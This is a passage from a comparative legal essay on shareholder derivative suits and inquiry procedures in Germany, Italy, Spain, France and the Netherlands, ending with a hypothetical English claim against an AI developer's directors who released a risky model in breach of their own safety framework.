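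Shareholders, including the investors' association SdK, asked the courts to annul the votes. They lost twice in the lower courts, but the Federal Court of Justice partly agreed with them in September 2025. It annulled the approval of the insurance settlement because Volkswagen had not stated in the meeting's agenda that it was giving up claims against other board members. Volkswagen had explained this in a report sent out with the agenda, but the court did not think that was enough. The court sent the Winterkorn and Stadler settlements back to the appeal court in Celle, which has to decide whether Volkswagen properly answered shareholders' questions about the two men's wealth.

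The court would not examine whether the sums were adequate. Approving a settlement is a business decision for the shareholders, and judges normally check it only for abuse.

Volkswagen (2026) asked its shareholders in June 2026 to approve a new insurance settlement worth €277.7 million and to confirm the deal with Winterkorn, but not the one with Stadler. A criminal court had convicted Stadler after he made his deal, which meant the pay he had offered to give up was never due to him, so most of his contribution had lost its value.

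The shareholders approved both proposals, and by late July SdK had challenged them in the Hanover Regional Court. It argues that the deals improperly benefit the large shareholders and the board members they protect. Fiedler (2026) reports in *VW-Vergleich vor Gericht* that SdK also thinks Volkswagen should have told shareholders more about Winterkorn's assets and how it arrived at the settlement sums.

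The litigation has forced Volkswagen to be more open, but it has not yet won the company more money. The new insurance settlement is €7.7 million larger than the old one only because it includes an insurer that had agreed to pay in July 2025, before the court ruled.

### Higher thresholds in Italy and Spain

Germany's ownership threshold is low by continental standards. Italy introduced derivative claims for listed companies in 1998 and extended them to all stock corporations in 2003. Article 2393-bis of its Civil Code required claimants to hold 2.5% of the capital in a listed company and 20% in most others, although a company's articles could vary these figures within limits. Claimants in a listed company worth €10 billion would have needed shares worth €250 million. These thresholds predate the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto legislativo 27 marzo 2026, n. 47* (2026), a broad reform of capital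 markets law and the Civil Code's company rules, so a shareholder planning a claim now would need to check the amended Code.

Spain used to require shareholders to hold a 5% stake to request a general meeting to vote on suing the directors. Gelter explains that they could then sue if the board did not call the meeting, if the company did not act within a month of a vote to sue, or if the meeting voted against suing. A 2014 reform reduced the threshold to 3% for listed companies, which is also the highest threshold Texas now allows. The reform also let shareholders with the required stake go straight to court over a breach of the duty of loyalty.

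The usual argument for a threshold is that someone with very few shares has little to gain from an honest lawsuit, so she may have another reason for suing. Trower reasoned similarly about ClientEarth's 27 shares. With a threshold, shareholders at least know in advance how many shares they need, but small shareholders with good claims are shut out.

### How a threshold can help managers steal

Grechenig and Sekyra (2007), in *No Derivative Shareholder Suits in Europe*, argue that ownership thresholds also do harm by letting a dishonest manager know which shareholders to pay off, since only large ones can sue.

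Suppose a company has a 5% threshold. Anna owns 10% of the shares, and thousands of small investors own the rest. The manager takes €100 million from the company, which reduces the value of Anna's stake by €10 million. If she sues and the company recovers everything, she gets her €10 million back, less any costs she cannot recover.

The manager offers Anna €30 million not to sue. Any offer above €10 million would leave her better off than suing. If she accepts, she is €20 million better off than if he had stolen nothing, and he keeps €70 million. The small investors together lose €90 million, but none of them has enough shares to go to court.

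Without a threshold, the manager could not protect himself from a lawsuit this way, because any of the small investors could still sue. To prevent this, he would have to compensate every shareholder, which would use up the whole €100 million.

In Grechenig and Sekyra's model, large shareholders therefore share in the managers' theft instead of monitoring them. Small shareholders are not free-riding on other shareholders' lawsuits, since they have no right to bring one themselves. The model could also explain why large shareholders are more common in Europe than in the United States, because a large stake brings a share of the proceeds of the theft as well as dividends.

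The logic is sound, but it depends on the small investors being unable to combine. If a few hundred of them could find each other and reach 5%, Anna's silence would be worth much less. The manager also has to hide the payment from auditors and prosecutors. The model is about theft, so it is of little use for analysing reckless business decisions, which leave no stolen money to share and which a large shareholder who likes the risk would accept without a bribe.

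Ownership thresholds do not fully explain the lack of lawsuits. Before 2005, minority shareholders in Germany generally needed 5% or 10% of the capital, or shares with a large nominal value, to have a claim pursued. The reform cut this to 1% of the capital or €100,000 in nominal value, but there were still almost no applications. Derivative claims are also rare in Britain and France, which have no threshold.

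### Several obstacles and an easier route

Gelter's first explanation fits this evidence better. He calls it the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Shareholder suits become common only where a country meets four conditions together:

- a shareholder can sue without a minimum stake;
- the rules on costs and lawyers' fees make suing worthwhile;
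- she can get enough information to prove her case;
- she can sue controlling shareholders as well as directors.

Among the countries he compares, only the United States and Japan meet all four. If a country fails on even one, removing the other obstacles may achieve very little. This would explain why the German reform disappointed its supporters. It lowered the threshold and made the company pay the costs of claims that a court had admitted, but shareholders still could not get the evidence they needed to have a claim admitted.

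A theory with four conditions can explain almost any country with few lawsuits, because at least one condition will usually be unmet. The theory would be more convincing if a European country had met all four and suits had then become common, but this has not happened. It does usefully predict that changing one rule at a time will usually fail to make suits common.

Gelter's second explanation is that shareholders who want to go to court choose the easiest suit to bring. In Germany this is usually a rescission suit, which asks a court to annul a decision of the general meeting, as SdK did at Volkswagen. A shareholder with a single share can bring this suit without an admission procedure. She can often rely on a mistake in the agenda or an unanswered question, which is far easier to prove than dishonesty by board members. Germans have long complained about "predatory shareholders", who challenge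 a company's decisions in the hope that it will pay them to stop.

Gelter and two colleagues collected published cases from 2000 to 2007 in which controlling shareholders had allegedly enriched themselves. They found only two derivative suits in Germany, two in Italy and one in France. In most of the other cases, shareholders had gone to court by another route. Counting only derivative suits therefore makes European company law look less active than it is, though Gelter does not claim that the other routes work as well as American derivative suits.

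A rescission suit is a poor substitute when the complaint is about risk. It can annul a shareholder vote but cannot make a manager pay damages, and a management board does not usually need a shareholder vote to launch a dangerous product. Shareholders vote every year on whether to approve the boards' conduct, and the Volkswagen claimants challenged those votes too. They lost because the appeal court would annul such a vote only for a serious and unambiguous breach of the law or the company's articles.

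## France's open right to sue and the Dutch inquiry procedure

France imposes none of Germany's conditions on a shareholder who wants to sue a director on her company's behalf. She needs only one share, and she does not have to ask the company to sue first, get a court's permission, or show dishonesty or a gross breach. French shareholders still rarely sue. The Netherlands has no general derivative claim, but Dutch shareholders can ask a court in Amsterdam to investigate how the board runs their company and, if necessary, to suspend directors.

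### The French claim

French lawyers call the claim the *action sociale ut singuli*, meaning the company's claim brought by an individual. It dates from 1867. According to Gelter, the original law contained a 5% threshold, but the courts soon decided that it applied only to shareholders suing as a group. Article L.225-252 of the Commercial Code now governs the claim in public companies (*sociétés anonymes*). According to the translation in French Business Law's *Article L225-252 of the French Commercial code*, any shareholder may sue the directors or the chief executive for the company's entire loss, and the damages go to the company.

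Directors are liable under article L.225-251 for breaking company law, breaching the company's articles or mismanaging the business. Mismanagement is a vague standard, which makes outcomes hard to predict, but it covers far more than serious wrongdoing. A claimant might also cite article L.225-35, which resembles section 172 of the British Act. As reproduced by Panthéon-Sorbonne, the French article requires the board to act in the company's interest while considering the social and environmental issues its business raises.

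The claimant has to bring the company into the case, or the court cannot rule. Under article R.225-170, the court can appoint someone else to represent the company if its usual representatives have a conflict of interest.

A majority of shareholders cannot stop the claim. Article L.225-253 voids any clause in the articles of association that makes a suit depend on the general meeting's approval or waives the right to sue in advance. It also prevents the general meeting from extinguishing a claim by a later vote, so a French board cannot rely on ratification. The majority rule principle of *Foss v Harbottle* therefore does not apply.

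Under article L.225-254, the claimant has three years to sue from the harmful event, or from its discovery if someone concealed it. The limit is ten years if the act is a *crime*, which in French law means one of the most serious offences. The three-year limit could be a problem when a danger develops slowly. If a court counts from the board's decision rather than the resulting loss, the claim may expire before the company has lost anything.

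The claim is also narrower than a British one. A shareholder can use it only against directors or the chief executive, as the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, confirmed in *Com. 19 mars 2013, n° 12-14.213*. The shareholder can seek only damages, and Gelter reports that French courts have refused to let shareholders use the claim to obtain an injunction. ClientEarth's 27 shares would have been enough to sue in France, but it wanted an injunction and a declaration, and it did not claim that Shell had already suffered a particular loss.

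### Two rulings that made suing easier

In 2025 the Cour de cassation removed two obstacles that lower courts had placed on shareholders' claims. The first case, from Guadeloupe, concerned a private limited company, whose shareholders have a similar right to sue. The claimants had inherited their shares from the company's former manager, whose ex-partner then ran the business. After she left, the company and the claimants sued her together. The appeal court rejected the shareholders' claim because it thought they could sue only if the company did not. In May 2025 the Cour de cassation held that shareholders have their own right to sue, even when the company is also suing.

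In the second case, a shareholder of the pipe company Société des tubes de Montreuil sued four of its directors in November 2009. In July 2019, while the case was still undecided, the company cancelled her shares, which it had bought from her. The directors argued that she could no longer act for a company she had left, and the Paris appeal court agreed. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt du 18 juin 2025* (2025) reversed this because a claimant only needs to be a shareholder on the day she files. Delaware's courts, by contrast, expect a claimant to keep her shares until the case ends.

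In CREDA's *Action ut singuli* (2025), the law professor Jean-Baptiste Barbieri welcomes both rulings. He points out that if claimants could not continue a case after losing their shares, directors would have a strong incentive to force troublesome shareholders out. But he thinks the system needs much bigger changes, because neither ruling helps with the cost of suing. The Montreuil case went back to the appeal court for another hearing almost 16 years after it began.

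### Start-ups and the simplified company

Many French start-ups are *sociétés par actions simplifiées* (SAS) rather than public companies. The SAS is a flexible form that lets founders write most of the internal rules. Mistral AI, which develops AI models in Paris, was set up as one. Large businesses use the form too. The HCJP, a committee that studies French financial law, counted 840,000 SAS in July 2019 and found that they made up 56% of commercial companies with more than 1,000 employees.

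Shareholders of an SAS can bring the same claim, though the Code provides for it indirectly. Article L.227-1 applies the rules for public companies to an SAS, with a list of exceptions that does not include L.225-252. Article L.227-8 applies the rules on directors' liability to the president and other officers of an SAS.

An SAS does not need a board of directors. If its founders and investors create a committee to oversee the president, it may be unclear whether the committee's members are officers whom a shareholder can sue. Lawyers also disagree about whether the articles can limit an officer's liability to the company. Grands Colloques' *La protection du dirigeant social* considers this doubtful but notes that some writers think it possible, because an SAS is governed largely by contract.

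Getting a share at all is a bigger difficulty for a campaigner. An SAS cannot list its shares on a regulated stock exchange, so an outsider has to find a founder, employee or investor willing to sell, and the articles may require the company to approve the buyer.

### Why French shareholders seldom sue

Nobody seems to have made a full count of French suits. Specialists cited by Gelter call them rare or insignificant in number, and in 2025 CREDA still described the claim as little used.

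Barbieri blames the cost, which a shareholder has to pay in advance without knowing whether she will get it back. The court charges very little, but she needs a lawyer and perhaps an expert. If she wins, the judge can order the defendants to contribute to her lawyer's bill, but usually awards much less than she spent. In the Montreuil case, the Cour de cassation awarded the shareholder €3,000 toward the costs of her successful appeal.

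To use invented figures, suppose a shareholder with 0.01% of a company sues and recovers €200 million for it. Her shares gain €20,000 in value. If her lawyer charges €200,000 and the judge awards her €20,000 towards that fee, she loses €160,000 overall despite winning the case. She cannot avoid this loss by agreeing to pay her lawyer only a share of the winnings, because French law forbids it.

Low costs awards also protect a French shareholder who loses, since she will probably owe the other side little. She therefore faces far less risk than ClientEarth did against Shell. The loser-pays rule cannot be the main reason French shareholders don't sue, although it is often used to explain the lack of suits across Europe.

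Evidence is the other obstacle. French claimants have no equivalent of American disclosure, and the directors control most of what the company reveals. Shareholders with 5% can ask a court to appoint an expert to examine particular management decisions. A smaller shareholder can sue with just one share, but to get an expert she has to apply under the general rules of civil procedure and pay for the work herself, so finding out what happened costs her more.

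A shareholder may do better in the criminal courts. A director who knowingly uses the company's property or credit against its interests, in bad faith, commits *abus de biens sociaux* (abuse of corporate assets) and can go to prison for up to five years. A shareholder can file a criminal complaint and join the case as a civil party. If the alleged abuse could have harmed the company, an examining magistrate then has to investigate and can demand the company's documents. Gelter says the shareholder pays no court fees and takes no litigation risk. Since a ruling in 2000, the criminal courts have also let shareholders claim damages for the company, even if it has its own representative in the case.

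French courts convicted between 416 and 480 people a year of this offence from 2000 to 2006, and about a fifth of them went to jail. Most of the cases probably involved small firms, and the figures include prosecutions that no shareholder started. But British judges receive only about three applications a year for permission to continue a derivative claim. A French shareholder whose director is stealing therefore has good reason to prefer going to the magistrate over bringing a civil suit.

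That explains less about claims like ClientEarth's. A board that honestly misjudges a danger has not abused the company's assets, so the magistrate cannot help, and the shareholder's only option is the rarely used civil claim.

The French experience is awkward for both sides of the 2006 British debate. France has no permission stage, no wrongdoer control requirement and no ratification, yet it has not had the flood of claims that some members of the House of Lords feared. But reformers who want to abolish the permission stage cannot expect much from that alone. French shareholders can sue without permission but must pay their own lawyers, while German law makes the company pay once a court has admitted the claim, a stage almost no shareholder reaches. Gelter's theory of several necessary conditions would predict both results.

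France is weaker evidence about countries where claimants have stronger incentives to sue. If British claimants could pay their lawyers a percentage of what the company recovered, the permission stage might be the only barrier to weak claims.

### The Dutch inquiry procedure

A Dutch shareholder with a complaint about the board can apply to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialised division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, for an inquiry into the company's policy and conduct. She asks the court to find out what went wrong and correct it, and does not have to prove that the company lost money.

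She does need a substantial holding. CMS's *New legislation on efficient shareholder dispute resolution in the Netherlands* gives the threshold as 10% of the shares in a company with issued capital of up to €22.5 million, and 1% in a larger one. Issued capital is the nominal value of the shares, so a start-up worth billions can fall within the €22.5 million limit, and its investors will normally need 10%.

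Listed companies could once benefit from this too, by keeping their nominal capital low. AMS Advocaten's *Access to the inquiry procedure* explains that this made an inquiry practically impossible to obtain at some of them. De Brauw (2024) describes the reform that ended this on 1 January 2025. Shareholders in any listed company now qualify with 1% of the capital or shares worth €20 million, which is 0.1% of a company worth €20 billion. ClientEarth could not have qualified alone, but the investors who backed its claim held 12.2 million Shell shares and would have qualified easily if Shell had been a Dutch company.

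Trade unions can also apply. The court's advocate general, a public official, can apply when the public interest requires it. Keay wants British courts to hear derivative applications from employees, and Dutch law already gives employees' unions a similar right.

The case can then go through two stages. In the first, the judges decide whether there are well-founded reasons to doubt that the company's policy is sound. If there are, they appoint investigators, who can examine the company's books and question its directors. In the second, the judges read the report and decide whether it shows mismanagement. If it does, they can dismiss directors, appoint temporary ones, cancel decisions of the board or the shareholders, and dissolve the company.

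The court cannot award damages in a Dutch inquiry. The company normally pays for the investigation, though it can ask the court to make the responsible directors repay the cost. A finding of mismanagement will help anyone who later sues those directors. An applicant whose request had no proper basis may have to compensate the company.

The court can also order immediate measures during the case, and often considers these first. AMS Advocaten's *The inquiry procedure as a lever and the WAGEVOE Act* lists some of them, including suspending a director, adding a new one with a casting vote, taking away a shareholder's voting rights, and placing her shares under someone else's control. These orders have been available since 1994. They often settle the dispute, so many cases never need a full investigation.

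Shareholders use the Dutch inquiry procedure fairly often. Gelter reports 23 cases involving listed companies between 2000 and 2007, of which minority shareholders brought 19. That is about three a year in a country with far fewer listed companies than Britain, where Armour and colleagues found almost no suits against directors of listed companies. The threshold at the time was 10% or a fixed nominal amount. A threshold therefore does not rule out regular use if the procedure is quick, the company pays and the court investigates.

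### AkzoNobel and the limits of review

The best-known recent test of the procedure was a dispute over AkzoNobel, a Dutch paint company. In spring 2017 its American rival PPG made three offers to buy it. The last valued AkzoNobel at €26.9 billion, almost 40% above its share price before the bidding began. AkzoNobel's boards refused to negotiate. They said the offers were too low, carried serious risks, and made no firm commitments to employees and others who depended on the company.

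Elliott, an activist hedge fund with 3.25% of the shares, wanted the company to enter talks. Fortune's *Activist Investor Elliott Heads to Court to Oust Akzo Chairman* (2017) reports that it assembled a group of investors holding the 10% needed to request a shareholders' meeting, where they wanted a vote on dismissing Antony Burgmans, the chairman of the supervisory board. The company refused to hold the meeting, and Elliott asked the Enterprise Chamber for an inquiry and an immediate order to call the meeting.

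The case moved quickly. Elliott had filed by 9 May, and AkzoNobel's 82-page *Statement of Defence* (2017) is dated 18 May. The judges heard the case on 22 May and refused the immediate measures a week later.

Vos (2017), in *Akzo Nobel*, explains their reasons. The management board sets the company's strategy under the supervisory board's oversight, and responding to a bid is part of strategy. The boards had no general duty to negotiate with PPG or to consult shareholders before refusing. They had met more than 15 times about the offers and taken advice from several experts, so they had not been careless. They could turn down a bid that most shareholders supported and that would have earned those shareholders more money, because Dutch directors must weigh the interests of everyone with a stake in the company.

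The judges also thought Elliott's real aim in attacking the chairman was to change the strategy, and they did not accept that shareholders could pressure the board in this way. Their reasoning was partly procedural, since Elliott should have asked a different judge to order the meeting. But they told AkzoNobel to repair its relationship with its shareholders. The pension scheme USS, one of the largest shareholders, had accused the board of disregarding their rights. ICIS's *Dutch court rejects AkzoNobel’s shareholder request to remove chairman* (2017) cites analysts who said the court would keep considering whether AkzoNobel had been open enough with shareholders about PPG's offers.

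PPG withdrew on 1 June. Elliott then went to the other court and lost again in August, though the judge indicated that Elliott could seek Burgmans's dismissal after an upcoming shareholders' meeting, according to Fox Business's *Elliott Loses Latest Legal Battle Against Dutch Paint Maker Akzo Nobel*.

The judges deferred to the board at least as much as Trower did in *ClientEarth v Shell*. Trower thought shareholders who disliked Shell's strategy should say so by voting at a general meeting, but the Enterprise Chamber went further and let AkzoNobel's board postpone such a vote because it might have changed the strategy. If judges will not review a strategy on its merits, there is a strong case for letting shareholders vote on the people who chose it.

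A month earlier, the same court had been much tougher on Fortuna Entertainment Group, a Dutch company listed abroad that had asked its shareholders to approve a transaction with its controlling shareholder. Bootsma (2017), in *Fortuna Entertainment Group N.V*, reports that the judges found well-founded reasons to doubt the company's policy because it had seriously failed to inform the minority shareholders. Fortuna's decision involved a conflict of interest and missing information, which a judge can recognise without knowing whether the deal was good.

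### Whether an inquiry suits long-term risk better

The chemical company in the earlier example has a storage tank with a 1 in 50 chance of failing each year, or about 18% over ten years. Until the tank fails, the company has probably lost nothing, so a French shareholder has no damages to claim. A British shareholder could sue over a proposed act, but the engineers' report is in the company's files, which the shareholder may not be able to see.

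A Dutch shareholder with a large enough stake could act before the tank fails. She would need some sign of trouble, such as a regulator's warning or an engineer's resignation. If the judges thought it serious, their investigators could find the report. If the managing director had hidden it, the judges could suspend him and appoint someone to put it before the board, without having to decide whether the tank needs replacing. This avoids Trower's worry about supervising a business through an injunction, because the court changes who makes the decision without making it itself.

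An inquiry therefore seems better than a damages claim for dangers that a board has overlooked or that someone has kept from it, but not obviously better for dangers that the board knows about and accepts. Directors who read the report, took advice, met 15 times and kept the tank would look much like AkzoNobel's boards. The Dutch duty to consider everyone with a stake in the company might help a claimant who could show that the directors had ignored the neighbours' safety. But it also gives directors more reasons to cite in defence of whatever they decide, and AkzoNobel's directors cited such reasons when they turned down a higher price for their shareholders.

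The procedure's speed is useful but also risky, because judges may suspend a director on a few weeks' evidence. Even if the investigation later clears him, the company may never return to its old direction. A temporary director may know little about the technology. AMS Advocaten notes that parties often use the procedure to gain leverage in shareholder disputes. An investor could use a safety complaint to gain influence over a company she wants to control or sell.

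Directors may also fear an inquiry less than a lawsuit, because they can lose their jobs and reputations but do not have to pay damages unless the company sues them separately. This matters less after a very large disaster, because directors could repay only a small fraction of the loss, as at Volkswagen. In such cases, the power to step in beforehand is more useful than the right to claim damages afterwards.

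The advocate general's right to apply for an inquiry could be the most valuable feature of the Dutch procedure when the danger is mainly to the public, since it doesn't depend on a shareholder's willingness to act. But the advocate general would have to persuade the same judges under the same test as other applicants, and those judges have been reluctant to choose a company's strategy.

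## A claim over catastrophic AI risk, tested step by step

No English court seems to have ruled on a derivative claim over catastrophic AI risk, so this section applies the existing tests to a hypothetical one.

ModelCo plc is an invented company, listed in London and worth £40 billion. It trains frontier models, which are some of the most capable AI models. Its published safety framework sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do if it finds them. In the framework, ModelCo commits not to release any model that could give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon until outside testers have confirmed that the safeguards work.

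ModelCo's newest model crossed that threshold in the company's own tests, and the outside testers wanted six more weeks. A competitor was about to release a similar model. The directors read the results, discussed them, and voted to release immediately. ModelCo disclosed all of this in a report published with the model. Nobody has been harmed so far.

A charity that campaigns on AI safety owns 50 ModelCo shares. It sues the whole board for breaching sections 172 and 174 of the Companies Act. It wants a declaration that the directors broke their duties and an injunction stopping ModelCo from supplying the model until the testers have confirmed the safeguards.

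### Standing and honest belief

The hypothetical charity can establish standing as easily as ClientEarth did. The charity's 50 shares are enough, as long as it is on ModelCo's register of members.

Section 172 is also about as hard for the charity to use as it was for ClientEarth. ModelCo's directors honestly thought that releasing the model was best for the company, and none of them deceived the others, so *Saxon Woods* does not help the charity. Ahern (2026), in *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, describes the exceptions to the test of honest belief as very limited and litigation over the duty as "extraordinarily rare". None of the exceptions fits ModelCo. Ahern writes about companies that use AI rather than develop it, but directors of both owe the same duty.

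The charity would stress that the board broke its own framework. That does not by itself breach section 171, because the framework is not part of the company's articles, and a board can normally change a policy it has adopted. ClientEarth made a similar argument about Shell's 2050 target, and Trower replied that judges should leave both the strategy and the means of achieving it to the directors. The charity's argument is somewhat stronger, because Shell still had 27 years to meet its target, whereas ModelCo promised not to do a particular thing and then did it. Even so, directors can honestly believe that breaking a promise is good for the company.

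### The safety framework as evidence

The charity has a better case under section 174 than ClientEarth did. It must show that no reasonably careful board would have released the model. The framework is evidence of what ModelCo's directors thought was careful before a competitor put them under pressure. That evidence is not conclusive, because a company can promise to do more than the law requires.

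The hypothetical makes the charity's case easier here, because real frameworks are seldom this firm. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those levels. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 had failed to publish the frameworks they promised.

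*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. OpenAI's framework lets its leadership accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards. If ModelCo's framework had included that provision, the directors could have released the model without breaching the framework.

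Some frameworks also compare a model's risk with what competitors are doing. Unlike the previous version, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allows the company to justify a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk competitors already pose. A similar clause would have been useful to ModelCo's directors, since their competitor was about to release a similar model.

Companies can also rewrite these documents. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own, though Stelling and colleagues note that it explained its reasons at length. If ModelCo's board had amended its framework a week before the release, claimants would have no broken promise to sue over, and the suspicious timing alone would not be a breach of duty.

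ModelCo is therefore easier to sue than a competitor that promised nothing. Shell's climate targets raised the same problem, and it may be worse here because AI companies are still working out what their frameworks should contain. Low standards elsewhere in the industry help the defendants, who could argue that most competitors would not have waited for outside testers either. A judge can find that a whole industry is careless, but would need strong evidence.

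### Experts and the problem of measurement

Given ClientEarth's experience, the hypothetical charity should file expert reports from the start. ModelCo's published report is enough to show that the company broke its framework, but the charity needs an expert to explain why releasing the model six weeks early was so dangerous that no reasonable board would have done it. If the charity can afford this, its evidence will be better than ClientEarth's.

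The lack of an agreed way to measure the risk is a bigger problem here than it was for ClientEarth. People disagree about how an oil company should cut its emissions, but they can measure those emissions in tonnes. Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 companies less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and think the methods needed to measure the risk may not exist yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also found that companies' risk thresholds are often implicit and do not rest on measurable evidence of harm.

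Suppose the charity's expert thinks skipping the outside check created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster, and ModelCo's expert puts the chance at 1 in a million. There are no past disasters of this kind to test either figure against. A judge would probably conclude that reasonable directors could disagree.

The charity can avoid some of this by relying on ModelCo's own test, because ModelCo chose the method, set the threshold, and reported that the model had crossed it. But the charity would also have to address the other considerations the directors had to balance, which ClientEarth did not do. These include the revenue and customers ModelCo might have lost by waiting.

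The charity would do better to challenge how the board made its decision, as Lord Sales advised future climate claimants to do. It could question whether anyone asked what the testers still had to check or whether they could finish sooner, and whether the directors considered releasing the model to a few trusted customers first. If the directors did none of this, a judge could criticise them without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But the answers are in the board minutes, which the charity cannot see.

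### Harm to the world and loss to the company

Trower recorded that ClientEarth accepted it had to show the directors' approach would harm Shell's members. ClientEarth could at least argue that oil fields might become worthless while Shell still owned them. The hypothetical charity has a much weaker case, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who do not own ModelCo shares.

Suppose releasing the model early earns ModelCo an extra £300 million, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a disaster that kills a million people and bankrupts the company. The shareholders can lose no more than the £40 billion their shares are worth, so their average loss is £40 million, and the early release leaves them £260 million better off on average. The average death toll is 1,000. The chance of disaster would have to exceed 0.75%, or an average of 7,500 deaths, before the early release cost the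 shareholders money on average.

Directors can refuse the gamble, and a decent board would. Section 172 requires them to consider the community and the company's reputation, but their duty is to promote the company's success for its members, so it is hard to say that they breach it by taking a bet that favours those members. Many members also own shares in hundreds of other companies that a disaster would damage, but those losses probably do not count because section 172 concerns the success of this company.

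Petrin (2026) argues in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that a company's liability to outsiders should shape the duties its directors owe to the company, since a company that has to compensate victims suffers a loss itself. Courts have started to hold AI companies and their customers responsible for harm to outsiders. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, and an American court accepted that releasing a chatbot linked to a child's suicide could give rise to a duty of care. After a company loses a case like this, its directors can hardly claim they were unaware of the risk.

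This works well for harms that are common enough to produce lawsuits and small enough for the company to pay for. It works less well for a catastrophe, because no earlier victims will have sued and the damages would far exceed ModelCo's assets, so the shareholders would escape most of the cost. Petrin also notes that a breach of duty is harder to show when managers could hardly have foreseen the harm. ModelCo's directors could not easily use that defence, because their own tests had shown the risk.

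The charity should therefore rely on more ordinary losses, such as fines, compensation claims, or customers leaving after a smaller incident. These are easier to prove, but they make the claim sound less urgent. A director could reasonably decide that £300 million is worth a moderate risk of bad publicity.

### An order the court could enforce

ClientEarth asked the court to order a lawful climate strategy, which Mr Justice Trower thought far too vague. The hypothetical charity asks for a much better order, which would bar ModelCo from supplying one named model until named testers have confirmed in writing that its safeguards work. Anyone could tell whether ModelCo was obeying, and the court would not have to supervise its business.

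Time is a serious problem, though. The testers need only six weeks, and Trower's two refusals, both at the first stage of the process, came more than two months apart. The charity could ask for an interim injunction, which would apply until the court decided the case. But a judge would normally require the charity to promise to compensate the other side if the injunction turned out to have been unjustified. The compensation could be £300 million, which the charity could not promise to pay.

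The order is also useless if ModelCo has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), because people all over the world would have copies that the company could not take back.

### Motive, votes and costs

The charity's motive is probably an even bigger weakness than ClientEarth's was. The charity holds 50 shares worth £500 in total, and it exists to prevent AI disasters. Trower J inferred from similar facts that ClientEarth's real interest was not Shell's success. ClientEarth could reply that its policy agenda also served Shell's long-term value. The AI charity would find this harder to argue, because its main fear is that a million people will die, and almost all the harm it wants to prevent would fall on people outside the company.

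The charity starts in a better position than the claimant against Shell did, because Shell's shareholders had voted for its strategy, while ModelCo's have never voted on the release. But ModelCo may be able to remove this advantage by calling a meeting and asking shareholders to ratify the decision. It is easier to ask them to approve one completed act than a strategy that will run until 2050. The big institutions could vote, and if their shares had risen since the release, many would probably support the board.

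The claim might be cheaper to fight than ClientEarth's because it concerns one decision, though experts' fees would offset some of the saving. Trower's reasons for making ClientEarth pay Shell's costs would mostly apply here too, so the charity should ask for a cap on costs at the start.

On these facts a judge would probably refuse permission to continue the claim. The charity can point to a clearer broken promise than ClientEarth could, and it is asking for a better order. But the directors acted openly, the risk is harder to measure, and the company itself may lose little.

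### If the board breaks a safety law

Now suppose ModelCo also sells the model in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced models on the EU market. *AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example. Wherever they are based, these developers must assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose.

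A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following a Code of Practice. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They must also base their release decisions on whether the systemic risks are acceptable, under a measure quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). But the Code is optional (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and a company can comply with the Act in other ways, so departing from the Code does not prove that ModelCo broke the law.

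The claim therefore depends largely on how clear the breach is. If ModelCo did a risk assessment and the charity thinks it was poor, the dispute is again about whether the directors' judgment was reasonable. The paperwork may even help the directors. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, argue that the Act does not regulate boards directly but raises expectations of what careful directors do. They also warn that checklists and audit trails can satisfy regulators without anyone having thought hard about the risk. They are mainly concerned with companies that use AI, but an AI developer's board can just as easily use extensive records to cover for a lack of careful thought.

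The case would be very different if the European Commission, which enforces these rules, ordered ModelCo to withdraw the model and the directors kept selling it because they expected the profits to exceed the fine. Ahern cites a 2024 English case arising from the Cambridge Analytica scandal for the point that a decision to act illegally is clearly not in a company's interests. The directors could no longer present their choice as an ordinary business judgment. The company would also face a definite loss, since the Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, that is up to £300 million, which equals the whole profit from releasing early. The charity could ask the court to make ModelCo obey the order the Commission had already written. Shareholders probably could not ratify deliberate lawbreaking.

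The directors would reply that the AI Act is foreign law for a British company, and Trower did reject a separate duty to make Shell obey the Dutch court. But ClientEarth had not shown that Shell's directors meant to defy that court, whereas ModelCo's directors are openly defying the Commission. A judge could therefore find a prima facie breach of the ModelCo directors' ordinary duties without creating a new one.

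This version could get permission, although the charity would still have to overcome the inference about its motive. The directors could also argue that a lawsuit adds nothing when the Commission is already acting. The charity's best answer is that the Commission fines the company, and only a claim on the company's behalf can recover that money from the people responsible.

A law can also make it illegal for a company to break its own framework. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer does so, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a fine is trivial for a £40 billion company, but the law would help the charity by making the release a question of compliance.

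### If an executive hides the test results

Suppose instead that ModelCo's chief executive was the only director to see the results. He thought the testers were overcautious, so he told the other directors that the testers had approved the safeguards. The board then voted for the release.

He has probably breached section 172, even if he sincerely believed in the release, because he deceived the people who were supposed to make the decision. In a similar example, Ahern suggests that a director who chairs a board's technology committee might not be acting in good faith if they don't tell colleagues about problems that an audit found in an AI system.

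Most of the other obstacles are smaller too. The judge can decide whether the chief executive lied without an expert or an agreed way of measuring biological risk. The charity can ask the court to order him to give the full results to the board. That order is precise and leaves the decision about the model to the directors. Shareholders cannot properly ratify conduct that nobody has told them about.

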